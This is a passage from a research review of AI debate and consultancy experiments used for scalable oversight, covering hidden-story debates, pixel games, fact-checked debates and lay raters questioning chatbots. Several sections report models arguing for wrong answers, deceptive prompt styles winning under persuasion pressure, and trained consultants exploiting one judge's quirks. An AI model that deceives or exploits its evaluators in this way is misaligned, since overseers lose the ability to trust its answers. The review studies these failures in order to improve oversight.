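Here E₁ and E₂ are the debaters' ratings. With best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, had −60. The 201-point difference means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them. Every pair argued each question twice, swapping answers, so that no debater got a high rating by drawing the easier side. A rating therefore measures persuasiveness and doesn't depend on knowing the right answers.

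Twenty debaters from several model families took part in a tournament. They differed in how much sampling they used and whether another model critiqued their drafts. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. In these debates, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

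With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as the researchers selected more persuasive arguments. The consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary training already makes chatbots good at arguing for correct answers, so selection can improve their arguments for wrong answers more.

This supports Michael and colleagues' guess much better than their comparison of people with GPT-4 did, because best-of-N sampling changes persuasiveness without changing the underlying model. But the more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotes and fewer fake ones, so the judge may have benefited more from better evidence than from better arguing.

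A smaller test with human judges gave a similar but less orderly result. The judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was almost the same with both weaker debaters, even though the debaters' ratings differed by 139 points. Model judges and people evidently aren't persuaded by quite the same things, and a rating based on one may not apply to the other.

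### Why the quotes matter so much

Without quote checking, a dishonest debater could invent a rival story. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the honest debater convinced the judge by quoting a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The opponent could have made up a passage in which Pashkov orders the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and accused the honest debater of inventing the car. Each would have said the other was lying, and the judge couldn't have checked the book. Because the events are fictional, no outside source would have helped either.

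The program breaks this tie because only the honest debater's passage passes the check. A dishonest debater can still quote a genuine sentence out of context, but the opponent can reply with the sentences around it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They suggest that debates in other fields would need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They note that a model may have learned something in training without being able to cite a source for it.

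The researchers tested what the quotes contributed by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge quotes alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, since the dishonest side could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone, and adding arguments lowered its accuracy because prose gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment anyway because they made the format more natural for human readers.

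This is some evidence against the idea that judges learn from opposing arguments. It resembles the result of the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, in which snippets helped people and arguments added nothing. It also partly fills a gap in the study with human debaters, which had no condition with quotes alone. But the judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, and people may get more from arguments than it did, though 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. The test also doesn't show that debate is pointless, because opposing sides still chose the quotes.

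The researchers also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer (22% of consultancies and 12% of debates). They could assign several causes to one mistake. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | n/a |
| Honest party chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
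| Honest party did not answer the opponent adequately | n/a | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | n/a |
| Correct answer required a large inference beyond the text | 4% | 14% |

The honest debater often overlooked a sentence in the story that settled the question, or repeated an old quote instead of using it. This was the most common problem in the debates, and stronger debaters could fix it.

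Better debaters would help less with the 26% of mistakes in which quotes couldn't easily show the correct answer. For example, if the answer depends on something that never happens in a story, there is no sentence to quote. This category contains only about 15 of the roughly 60 mistaken debate judgements that the percentages imply. But the researchers had kept only questions with a clear answer in the text, which made the questions unusually well suited to quotation. This kind of mistake could be much more common in a field where most evidence can't be quoted.

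### Training debaters by self-play

Training can change the arguments a model produces, while best-of-16 sampling only selects among those it can already produce. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to debate QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then practised against itself.

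The researchers first gave the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, further training on human judgements from the two earlier studies. Before this, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even when the consultants had no training in persuasion, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat. The further training made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic.

During practice, the debater wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. The software played the debate to its end from both and recorded the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer, r₁ for one speech and r₂ for the other. These numbers set how strongly training should favour the first speech:

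target preference for speech 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leads to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target is about 80%. If they lead to 52% and 50%, the target is about 53%, so a trivial difference has little effect on what the model learns. The calculation again uses only the judge's opinion, not the correct answer.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only studied transcripts. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small but statistically clear gain (p < 10⁻⁶). Radhakrishnan's earlier training had shown no such relationship between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not change the judge's accuracy. The decline that Khan and colleagues found with persuasive consultants may therefore have depended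 partly on their judge's tendency to agree.

The two kinds of training also changed how the models argued. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers then replaced the trained judge with an untrained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The two judges ranked the debaters almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

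Arnesen and colleagues also built two stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate beats it. The table gives average accuracy across all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who is right half of the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
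| Double consultancy | Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches, with a chance to respond to each other | 77% |

Debate scores nine points higher than single consultancy. Double consultancy scores seven points higher than single consultancy, although neither consultant sees what the other has written. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Rebuttal, which was supposed to make lying difficult, could account for at most the other two points. Either these debaters were poor at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations. An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to find the flaw in an opponent's case, so the result doesn't show how much rebuttal by stronger models would help.

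### Newer tests and newer judges

All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, repeated the hidden-story design with Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They improved the instructions that told the models how to argue, without further training the models themselves. They started with 35 instructions in seven styles, such as rational argument, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, they ran tournaments, discarded the worse half of the instructions within each style, and had a model write variations on the rest.

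Instructions that won more debates again led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.892 for the smallest model, but the test used only ten questions. The researchers also kept one style deliberately inept throughout. Including incoherent debaters makes it easier to find a relationship between skill and accuracy, but doesn't show much about whether an excellent debater helps more than a good one. In another run, with 100 questions, deceptive instructions overtook rational ones in the last two generations. Pressure to persuade may favour truth on average and still reward debaters for learning to deceive.

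Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the style of an argument could sway human judges too, when models debated detective stories the judges hadn't read.

Before using a newer model as a judge, experimenters need to check that the story is still hidden from it by measuring a new no-text baseline. The 48% baseline that Khan and colleagues reported applies only to one judge and one set of questions. A model trained later, on more data, has had more chances to see the stories and the published answers, and debate transcripts from these experiments are now public as well. Stories written after the judge's training ended would be safer, because the judge can't have memorised them.

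## Games and invented worlds with an adjustable gap

An experimenter who hides a story from the judge can count the words that debaters quote from it, but can't easily measure how much the judge learns from them. Simpler material allows finer control. The earliest debate experiment used pictures and controlled exactly how many pixels the judge saw.

### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for supervising systems that are better than people at a task. They had few such systems to test it on, and the language models of the time couldn't hold a debate, so they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, using extra knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. This differs substantially from the paper's theoretical case for debate, which draws on complexity theory and concerns debaters who can do more computation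 than the judge.

The game uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge is an image classifier that the researchers first trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and then left unchanged.

1. Both players see the image, and each claims a digit. One claim is true and the other is false.
2. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
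3. The judge scores all ten digits from those pixels. The player whose digit has the higher score wins.

Players can't lie about a pixel, but they can reveal misleading ones. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), illustrates a game about a handwritten 5. Alice falsely claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most sixes are blank. After seeing six pixels, the judge correctly chooses 5.

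The players needed no training. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue and used the judge to evaluate the outcomes. The table gives the judge's accuracy when given random pixels and the honest player's win rate in debates.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
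| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar tried all nine false digits on every image, and honesty won only if it beat all nine. The true digit therefore had to outscore every other digit, just as it does with random pixels, so the debate figures are not inflated by having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten. The honest player's one advantage was that it could reveal different pixels against each lie. Committing the liar to one digit made so much difference because an honest player with two or three pixels can rule out one particular lie but not nine at once.

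A classifier given whole images labels about 99% of these digits correctly. In both versions of the game, debate closed about three quarters of the gap between the judge's accuracy with random pixels and that classifier's accuracy. Random pixels are a fairer baseline than the one in hidden-story experiments because the judge gets the same number of pixels with and without a debate, so the gain must come from which pixels it gets.

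Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because a 5 is easily mistaken for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player couldn't reveal one. Quotes from a story have the same limitation, since they can show what the text says but not what is missing from it.

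The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two players see the photograph and argue about it in ordinary language, and can draw rectangles to show the judge where to imagine things. Any statement may be a lie, but each player can reveal one true pixel during the game. In their example, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top and bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left. Alice then reveals that pixel.

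In this game, a player can use a single pixel to disprove a false claim about a colour at once, so a player who lets a claim stand effectively concedes it. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win, even though the staff usually slowed the judge's questions to give the liar time to invent details. The staff played informally and published no count of games.

### Varying the judge and the strength of the players

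The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether one player choosing pixels alone would have helped the judge as much as two opposing players. A 2026 follow-up, published as an informal forum post, added that comparison.

The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The experimenters also made a harder "whitened" version of each collection by removing the simple statistical differences between classes, so the judge had to recognise more complex patterns.

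In this version of consultancy, the consultant chose its own answer instead of being assigned one. It picked whichever class it could make the judge believe most strongly and revealed the four cells that best supported that class. In debate, one player chose a class in the same way, and an opponent picked half of the cells to undermine it. The main measure was how often the chosen class was correct.

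The experimenters could also adjust how well the players played. Each player ranked its options from best to worst and picked at random from the top few. A player limited to its top option played perfectly against the judge, while one that picked from all its options revealed random cells. The weakest consultant still had to name a class, and it named the one the judge favoured on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

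The table gives results for a judge trained only on random cells, as in 2018, on 10,000 test images per collection.

| Images | Judge with four random cells | Weakest consultant | Perfect consultant | Perfect debaters (four turns) | Classifier with the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
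| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Consultants became less truthful as they became stronger. A perfect consultant finds the rare sets of cells that make the judge confident of a wrong class, which a weak consultant seldom finds. Debate was much less affected, because an opponent can spoil a deceptive set by adding other cells. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with persuasive language models and hidden stories.

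But debate barely improved on the weakest consultant, and did worse on three of the six collections. Even with both players at the best strength for debate, the improvement was at most 2.9 percentage points. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mostly stopped the other player from exploiting the judge's blind spots, which could also have been achieved by having that player play less hard. The opponent didn't help the judge reach answers that were otherwise beyond it.

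They then trained new judges on the protocols themselves. At each step, the players made their best moves against the current judge, and the judge learned to give the true class a higher probability on the resulting cells. Every protocol allowed a search of 1,296 possible plays per image, so none had the advantage of a longer search.

Debate lost its advantage with these judges. On digits, a judge that saw the players' claims reached 94.4% with a consultant and between 88.3% and 94.1% in the different forms of debate. On whitened clothing, the best debate judge reached 76.1% and the consultancy judge reached 75.5%. The experimenters trained only one judge per condition, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The judges had learned to accept the player's claim in most cases while catching enough lies that players did not gain by lying.

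The two image experiments differ in whether they train the judge this way. Irving and colleagues kept theirs fixed because training it alongside the players requires the right answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. The follow-up's experimenters accept that their training is unrealistic, but defend it as a way to learn why debate works. The theory assumes a judge limited only in computing power, so if an advantage vanishes once the judge has learned the game, it probably had some other source. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions. People will still have blind spots that training can't remove, so protection against exploitation would be valuable even if it isn't the benefit the theory predicted.

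The experimenters expect their advice on method to carry over to realistic debates better than their accuracy figures:

- Judges should practise on the protocol they will judge, and should learn to predict the right answer itself. When the experimenters trained judges only to say whether a player's claim was correct, ten of 13 ended with players choosing the right class about 10% of the time, no better than chance.
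- Debaters should be free to propose the same answer, because on open-ended questions nobody can reliably tell whether two answers differ. The opponent should name its answer only after all the evidence is out. When it committed earlier, both players often named the same digit and had no reason to reveal useful cells. Judges that couldn't see the claims then scored about 58%.
- Before comparing debate with consultancy, researchers should check whether honesty already earns a consultant the highest reward. If it does, the comparison can't show that debate makes players more honest.

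They are more doubtful about the success of random evidence. A few random cells from a picture of a shirt usually suggest a shirt, but a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about its plot.

### Fact-checks that misled the judge

Another informal post from 2026 applied the same idea to text. Its author had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, with their politics, history and unresolved problems. The author also generated 106 questions that required combining several facts, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the Ossene Compact's economy relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. (It strengthened it, by forcing the Compact to develop iron smelting.)

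Two copies of Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. They held three debates per question, 318 in total. The judge was either the same model or an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Neither judge saw the description, but each could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the larger model that had the text, a fixed number of questions. The judge could ask only whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

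| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

A few fact-checks made both judges worse. This conflicts with an expectation in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that honest debaters could help a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. The experiment's author read the debates that a judge got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

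In one kind of mistake, the fact-checker rejected a roughly true claim because it took the wording literally. The larger judge asked whether the text stated that a party called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the proper answer was "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered "no". A judge with no other information will naturally take this to mean that the honest debater made up the payment. This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

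The other was confirming a true statement that didn't matter. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater stressed that the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes. If a judge checks that claim and gets a "yes", the dishonest debater looks reliable, although control of the passes doesn't settle which economy gained. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of this kind. A weak judge lacks the understanding of the dispute needed to pick a decisive claim to check.

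Khan and colleagues found checked quotes far more helpful, perhaps because their software checked every quote and had nothing to interpret. Here the judge checked only one or two assertions out of six speeches, and a model interpreted them. Theory suggests that very few checks could be enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues that if debate can decide a problem at all, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. That result assumes a verifier that inspects the right bits and reads them correctly.

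The larger judge's results are hard to attribute to chance, since its errors rose from about six to about 30 in 318 debates. The smaller judge's increase with a single fact-check could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 fact-checks could easily be chance too, because a judge with a 1.9% error rate would get 39 debates in a row right nearly half the time.

The gap may also have been small to begin with. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without reading any of the description or checking any facts, so fact-checks could barely improve its accuracy. The author didn't measure how often it would have picked the right answer from the question and the two options alone. In the blockade example, only the right answer cites figures (a year and a percentage), so the options themselves may have hinted at which was correct.

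### Exact gaps in small tasks

These designs solve two problems with experiments that use published stories. The experimenter knows exactly how many pixels or fact-checks the judge received and can change that number while keeping everything else the same. Contamination is also much less likely. Both Llama judges came out before anyone had written the descriptions of the three continents, so neither can have memorised them.

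The drawback is that the judge has very little to understand. The pixel judge can already recognize all ten digits and only needs to see more of the image, whereas a layperson judging a medical dispute may not know what many of the words mean. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) describes a related game in which a helpful and a misleading player reveal higher-level features of an image instead of pixels, but the judge still doesn't have to work out those features because another model extracts them.

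Such a simple judge is less of a drawback when researchers want to measure how many judgements oversight requires. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) used a six-pixel digit classifier as a stand-in for human judgement. Their protocol questions a single model, without relying on an honest debater, and repeatedly restores it to an earlier state so that it can't fit its answers to previous questions. The verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times to check calculations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. The method works only if the final result would hold despite a small share of wrong judgements, and the experiment didn't test whether people would judge well.

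The image follow-up also tested a minimal form of argument. Players could attach one of two symbols to each cell, and the judge could learn to interpret them in any way that helped. The symbols made almost no difference to accuracy. The experimenters suggest that a judge who reasons well but sees little doesn't need arguments, because it can work them out from the evidence. Arguments should help most when there is a skill gap, meaning the judge has the evidence but can't reason far enough from it.

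The invented continents allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of gap, because the author varied both the judge's ability and its access to facts. With no fact-checks, both judges read the same debates and lacked the same information, yet the smaller judge was wrong about ten times as often. Changing the number of fact-checks never had nearly as large an effect on either judge.

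## Lay raters on exam questions from fields they do not know

Exam questions from an unfamiliar field can create a skill gap as well as an information gap. Bowman and colleagues used such questions in 2022, in the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. Lay participants answered MMLU questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. Another group used the same chatbot to answer QuALITY questions under the five-minute limit, so the experiment covered a lack of time as well as a lack of knowledge.

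### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

Surge AI hired ten people, five for each task. The participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. They could ask it anything, including the exam question, and could press a button that cleared the conversation from the model's context but left it on their screen. On QuALITY, the model was given the whole story at the start. For each question, participants chose one of four answers and a confidence level.

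Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot, then a different 100 without help. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the right answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

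Bowman and colleagues excluded two of the ten supposed non-experts, one from each group, because they did too well alone for a sandwiching experiment. One scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model. They seemed to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to notice when a chatbot doesn't help.

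The table gives results for the remaining four people in each group.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone (floor) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (ceiling, from earlier work) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
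| Share of the gap closed by participants with the model | 55% | 63% |

Participants with the chatbot were more accurate than they were unaided, and they beat the model's best score by about ten points. The model's scores come from the full question sets, but each human score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of up to about four points. The lead over the model is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

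On MMLU, participants said they learned to trust the model on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many said they asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. Some erased the model's memory and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. On QuALITY, participants said they mostly used the model as a search tool, asking for a quote that contained the answer or picking an unusual word out of its reply and searching the story for it.

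The chatbot also made people more confident, sometimes without good reason. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims from the chatbot because its answers sounded confident and the participants had few ways to check them.

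They called the results encouraging, mainly as a sign that researchers could study oversight with existing models. They did not recommend the method for more capable systems. Besides the feedback and the exclusions, they noted that exam questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect practised this task. Oversight will matter most on tasks that differ more from a model's training data.

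### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped their participants succeed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) checked the transcripts to see whether people who questioned the model more did better.

On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each extra message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a right answer, so five more messages would correspond to a fall from an 80% chance of being right to about 74%. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. Recchia and colleagues found the same patterns in data from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.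 On QuALITY, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy in either dataset.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on MMLU may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone checking the model's work.

Suppose a person faces 100 exam questions with four options each. The person knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 right by luck, for a score of 55. The model gets 60% right both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the rest, the score is 40 + 36 = 76, which is 21 points better than the person alone and 16 better than the model alone.

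The 16 points come entirely from familiar questions that the model would have got wrong. On the 60 unfamiliar questions, the person accepts all 24 of the model's mistakes. In general, if k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy:

accuracy with the rule = k + (1 − k) × m

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

The table shows what happens as the model improves and the person stays the same.

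| Model alone | Person using the rule | Gain over the model | Share of the gap closed (floor 55%, ceiling 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 16 points | 47% |
| 75% | 85% | 10 points | 67% |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 87% |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points | 97% |

The gain over the model shrinks towards zero because the model makes fewer mistakes that the person could correct from memory. The gain can disappear while the model is still unreliable. If the model correctly answered every question the person knows but only 60% of the others, it would score 76% alone, and the person would add nothing.

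Meanwhile, the share of the gap closed rises from 47% to 97%, although the person never evaluates any of the model's claims. This share is measured from the unaided judge's score, so gains that come from the model's knowledge count as the judge's. When a model picks its own answer, an experiment therefore also needs a deference baseline. This is the score of a judge who always accepts the model's answer, and it equals the model's accuracy.

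The same arithmetic almost exactly reproduces the assisted participants' published score on MMLU. People who score 57.2% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers, if they guess on the rest. If they instead copied a model that was right on 57.2% of the questions they didn't know, they would score about 76%. This doesn't prove that participants did so, because the model is probably less accurate on questions that laypeople can't answer. If it got only 45% of those right, copying would give participants a score of 69%, and cross-examining the model might account for the remaining six points or so.

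Long conversations in the transcripts would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped, because people ask more about questions they find difficult. Four or five messages per question is also a lot for someone who simply copies the model. The reanalysis makes the MMLU result weak evidence of skilled oversight, but it doesn't establish how skilled the oversight was.

Nobody knows the answers to QuALITY's questions before reading the story, and Recchia and colleagues think this is why the pattern was absent there. Participants could still find some answers in five minutes (they scored 49% alone, compared with 25% for guessing), and the time limit left less room for conversations to vary in length. They also had the story in front of them and could check the quotes the model pointed them to. A person facing an unfamiliar medical question, with no reference book or web access,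 had nothing comparable to check the model against.

### When prior knowledge can hardly help

A better test would use questions people know almost nothing about. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the same paper, describes an experiment with 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. For Lojban, one was a valid sentence and the other was the same sentence with its words scrambled, so software that checks Lojban grammar could supply the answer key.

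Each participant answered four questions, one per field. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They had the tips that Bowman's participants had found useful, but no web access. Half of them also began by reading two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

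| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 69% |
| Participants after reading a one-turn debate and talking to the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Assisted participants without the debates did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003), while the accuracy of those with the debates did not differ significantly from the model's. The planned comparison between the two groups showed no significant overall gain from the debates.

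By design, participants could barely beat the model by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to it. With two options per question, a score of 55% means that they knew only about a tenth of the answers. Following this rule perfectly would have raised their score to 77.5%, which is 2.5 points above the model's.

Participants caught some of the model's mistakes. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. They rejected more correct answers than wrong ones, though there were three times as many correct ones.

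Only some of the 72 successes came from skilled questioning. In 20 cases, the model happened to argue for the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or conversations that yielded nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model that is consistently mistaken or lies competently.

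When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments in a one-turn debate got more questions right than participants who hadn't (p < 0.001). They also moved less strongly towards the model's answer in general. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it would mean that a method can help in the cases oversight is for while barely changing overall accuracy, because a model that is right 75% of the time produces few such cases.

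### Twenty minutes of research per question

Participants in that experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. The main experiment gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, each of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned at least $840. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Subject experts helped adapt them so that a web search wouldn't turn up the answer word for word.

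For each question:

1. The participant gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. The participant read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that these were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the probabilities. (GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.)
3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities.

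This is open consultancy in which participants could also consult outside sources. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the version with *klaku*, on the grounds that *krixa*, used in the other version, means "scream". In its research questions, GPT-4 then suggested looking up the exact meaning of each word.

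The extra guidance didn't help. Participants who received it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74% (p = 0.19). Both groups did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Among the 67 people in the first wave of recruitment, the guidance seemed to lower scores (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). This difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned a bonus for each right answer.

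Mediocre guidance is part of the explanation. Subject experts reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Laypeople need the suggestions because they don't know the subject, which also makes it hard for them to tell which ones are worth following.

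Ten more people did the same research without seeing anything from GPT-4. They also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to establish much, but someone with no legal or medical training can apparently get from near chance to 73% with a search engine. That would mean much of what these participants lacked was information they could look up. The rest may have been skill, or they may have had too little time.

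The scores of the ten also varied far more than the others' did, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four for participants who saw GPT-4's answers without guidance. Deference would produce the narrower spread, since people who mostly accept the same answers get similar scores. Seeing the model's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

### Growing more confident in wrong answers

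After 20 minutes of research, participants in both groups tended to trust GPT-4's answers more, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One who could not answer a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one claim in GPT-4's explanation may have become more confident in its conclusion, even if that claim wasn't the one in dispute.

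The rise in confidence doesn't prove bias on its own. Someone who looks for evidence against an answer and finds none can reasonably trust the answer somewhat more, provided the search would probably have uncovered a mistake. These participants may have overestimated how likely their searches were to uncover one. Separating this explanation from bias would require people to do the same research on the same wrong answers without knowing which answer the model favoured.

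Either explanation is a problem for oversight, and most hidden-story experiments can't detect it. Judges in those experiments usually start near 50–50 and don't know which answer the model would choose if asked. In practice, evaluators will often know what a system has claimed and will expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing judges the model's normal answer before a protocol begins, to test whether the protocol can overcome that expectation.

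### What the null results leave open

Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to simple protocols and two-option questions, and show little about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test debate over several rounds, in which an opponent could have pointed out the evidence participants missed. Confirmation bias might also be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate, for instance because the judges are experts. They designed the main experiment to detect an improvement of about eight points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

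More generally, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had done better than human judges in open consultancy with a leading model. Debate's successes had mostly been against consultants with assigned answers. Open consultancy can also be a harder baseline to beat than it was in their experiments. Fabien Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant a version in which developers train the consultant to make its chosen answer as convincing as possible.

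### Raters who lack only time

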